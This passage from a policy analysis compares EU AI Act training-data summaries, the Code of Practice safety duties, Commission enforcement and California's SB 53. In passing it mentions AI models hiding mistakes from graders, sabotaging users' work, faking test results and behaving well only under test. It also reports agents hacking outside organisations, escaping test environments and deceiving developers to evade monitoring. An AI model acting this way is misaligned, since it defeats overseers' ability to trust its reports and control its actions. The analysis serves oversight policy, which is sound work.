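| AI-written data | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models |
| Other sources | Data from OpenAI and its vendors, including examples of office work by experienced professionals |

OpenAI's answer about websites is the least useful to copyright holders. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template requires a list of the top 10% of scraped domains. OpenAI named no domains, so a newspaper can't tell from the summary whether its site was scraped.

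Even with a full list of domains, readers couldn't tell whether training encouraged honesty. In the template, developers describe where the data for every stage of training came from, but not which answers were rewarded. OpenAI's specialised models may have written examples for "instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety, and evaluation". Those examples could show a model admitting mistakes or hiding them from a grader.

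The names of the older GPT models are more helpful. Subliminal learning could pass a fault from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra, so testers who know of one in the older model have a reason to look for it in the newer one, although they can't tell from the summary whether it is there.

OpenAI also states that its description of the types and quantities of data applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The company could change which user ratings it rewards, as it did with GPT-4o, without making the summary inaccurate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) make the same statement about those models.

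### How other developers' summaries compare

Developers were slow to publish summaries until enforcement approached. Open Future, which campaigns for digital openness, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief passages about data with new models, far less detailed than the template. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft had replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". OpenAI dated its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July 2026 and its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026, a few days before the Commission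 could start imposing fines.

By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the same research group, Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The lab grades each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

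| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad, from the French company Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | C | D+ |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades depend on 242 checks, weighted by importance. One researcher scores a summary and a colleague verifies the scores, which is weaker than two independent assessments. Blankvoort and colleagues also count the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law. Still, the difference between Apertus and GPT-6 Astra is large, and small developers with open data have filled in the template well.

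Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 have the same grades even though they behaved differently in the vending test, so a buyer cannot infer from a good grade that a model is honest.

### A duty to test, justify and update

Unlike the Form, the safety and security chapter requires developers to do something before they can report it. The chapter deals with large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks such as chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

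A developer that signs the chapter first writes a framework that states when it will test a model and what level of risk it will accept, and gives its reasons. Before releasing a model, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and compares the results with its own criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It describes all this in a model report to the AI Office. It must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

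The Form's entry on bias in the data requires a description of "any methods implemented" to address it, "if any", so a developer that had used none could comply by saying so. The "if examined" items in TRIPOD+AI work the same way. Under the safety chapter, however, a developer that had not assessed the risk of losing control of its model would have broken its commitment, even if it openly admitted this.

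Having to justify a decision in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Suppose a developer writes that it will not release a model that sabotages its users' work in more than 1 in 1,000 tests, and then measures 3 in 1,000. To release the model, it has to reduce the rate or relax its criterion, and it must record any change to the framework in a dated entry explaining how and why. The AI Office could compare the two versions. A developer that had only promised to take sabotage seriously could release the model without contradicting anything it had written.

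The duty to update covers changes that a one-time description would leave out. A serious incident can trigger a new assessment, whereas OpenAI's training summary applies to later releases without a new test.

However, the developer still chooses most of the tests and the level of risk it will accept, so it can comply with weak tests or a lenient risk limit. Outside evaluators are the main check on this. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model has already been proven about as safe as another model or they cannot find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the model's activations, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. These are examples rather than a minimum, but they would help an evaluator investigate whether a model behaves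 well only because it recognises a test.

The chapter also leaves out much everyday dishonesty. It covers a tendency to deceive if that tendency could contribute to loss of control or large-scale manipulation, but a model that sometimes claims to have run a test it skipped would probably not pose a systemic risk. Developers can therefore comply without measuring how often this happens. The public may not see the model report, because signatories publish summaries only where necessary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

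### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it did not take on the transparency commitments. As of January 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They still have to obey the Act, and both Meta and DeepSeek have since published training summaries.

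Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In July, it adopted procedural rules for evaluating models itself, including through APIs, according to the law firm Sorainen. The power to evaluate models matters more for honesty than any entry on the Form, because the AI Office can use it to test developers' claims.

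The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two sets of requests, one to the 30 or so companies about copyright and a smaller one to selected developers of the most advanced models. The smaller set covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, developers' responses to the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. Asking how a developer responded to a recommendation is a good way to find out whether outside testing has any effect.

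A harder case followed in October, when the Commission was investigating incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The doubts probably arise because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter have agreed to assess risks during development too, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

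In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). All enforcement steps reported so far are requests for information, not fines.

### Trade secrets, cost and self-declarations

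Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* that developers object to the cost of the rules and the risk to their intellectual property. The Act already makes large concessions to secrecy. Regulators have to keep what they receive confidential, and Article 53 protects trade secrets in the information developers give downstream companies. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers have to name unlicensed private datasets in the public summary only if those datasets are publicly known.

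Some secrecy is reasonable because details of how the training data was put together could help a competitor. A competitor seems less likely to benefit from knowing that an assistant made false claims in 3% of tests. The current rules let developers keep the training details secret without requiring them to report such test results.

The objection that documentation costs too much is weak when applied to the Form. Its recommended answer lengths add up to about 3,000 words, most of them about facts the developer already knows. Risk assessments and outside evaluations cost far more, which is a good reason to require them only for the most capable models.

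Critics of the Act worry that regulators cannot check what companies tell them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Verification requires staff, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate.

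### California's penalty for false statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on publication than the EU Code does. As enacted in September 2025, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and with each new model they must publish a report that includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain why. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws on both SB 53 and the EU Code, so a company could probably use much of the same material for both.

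SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company up to the general maximum for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information, and under *Article 91* the company remains responsible even if its lawyers supplied the answer. The EU penalty can be far larger, but it applies to answers given to a regulator, and outsiders do not see those answers.

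California's law also requires developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This requirement would not cover, for example, a model lying to a customer about a refund.

A penalty for false statements works best when the law also requires specific statements. An investigator can check the logs if a developer reports that its model tried to evade monitoring in 2 of 10,000 sessions, but has little to check if the developer says it takes the risk of deception seriously. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to publish the vaguer statement unless the law required the specific one.
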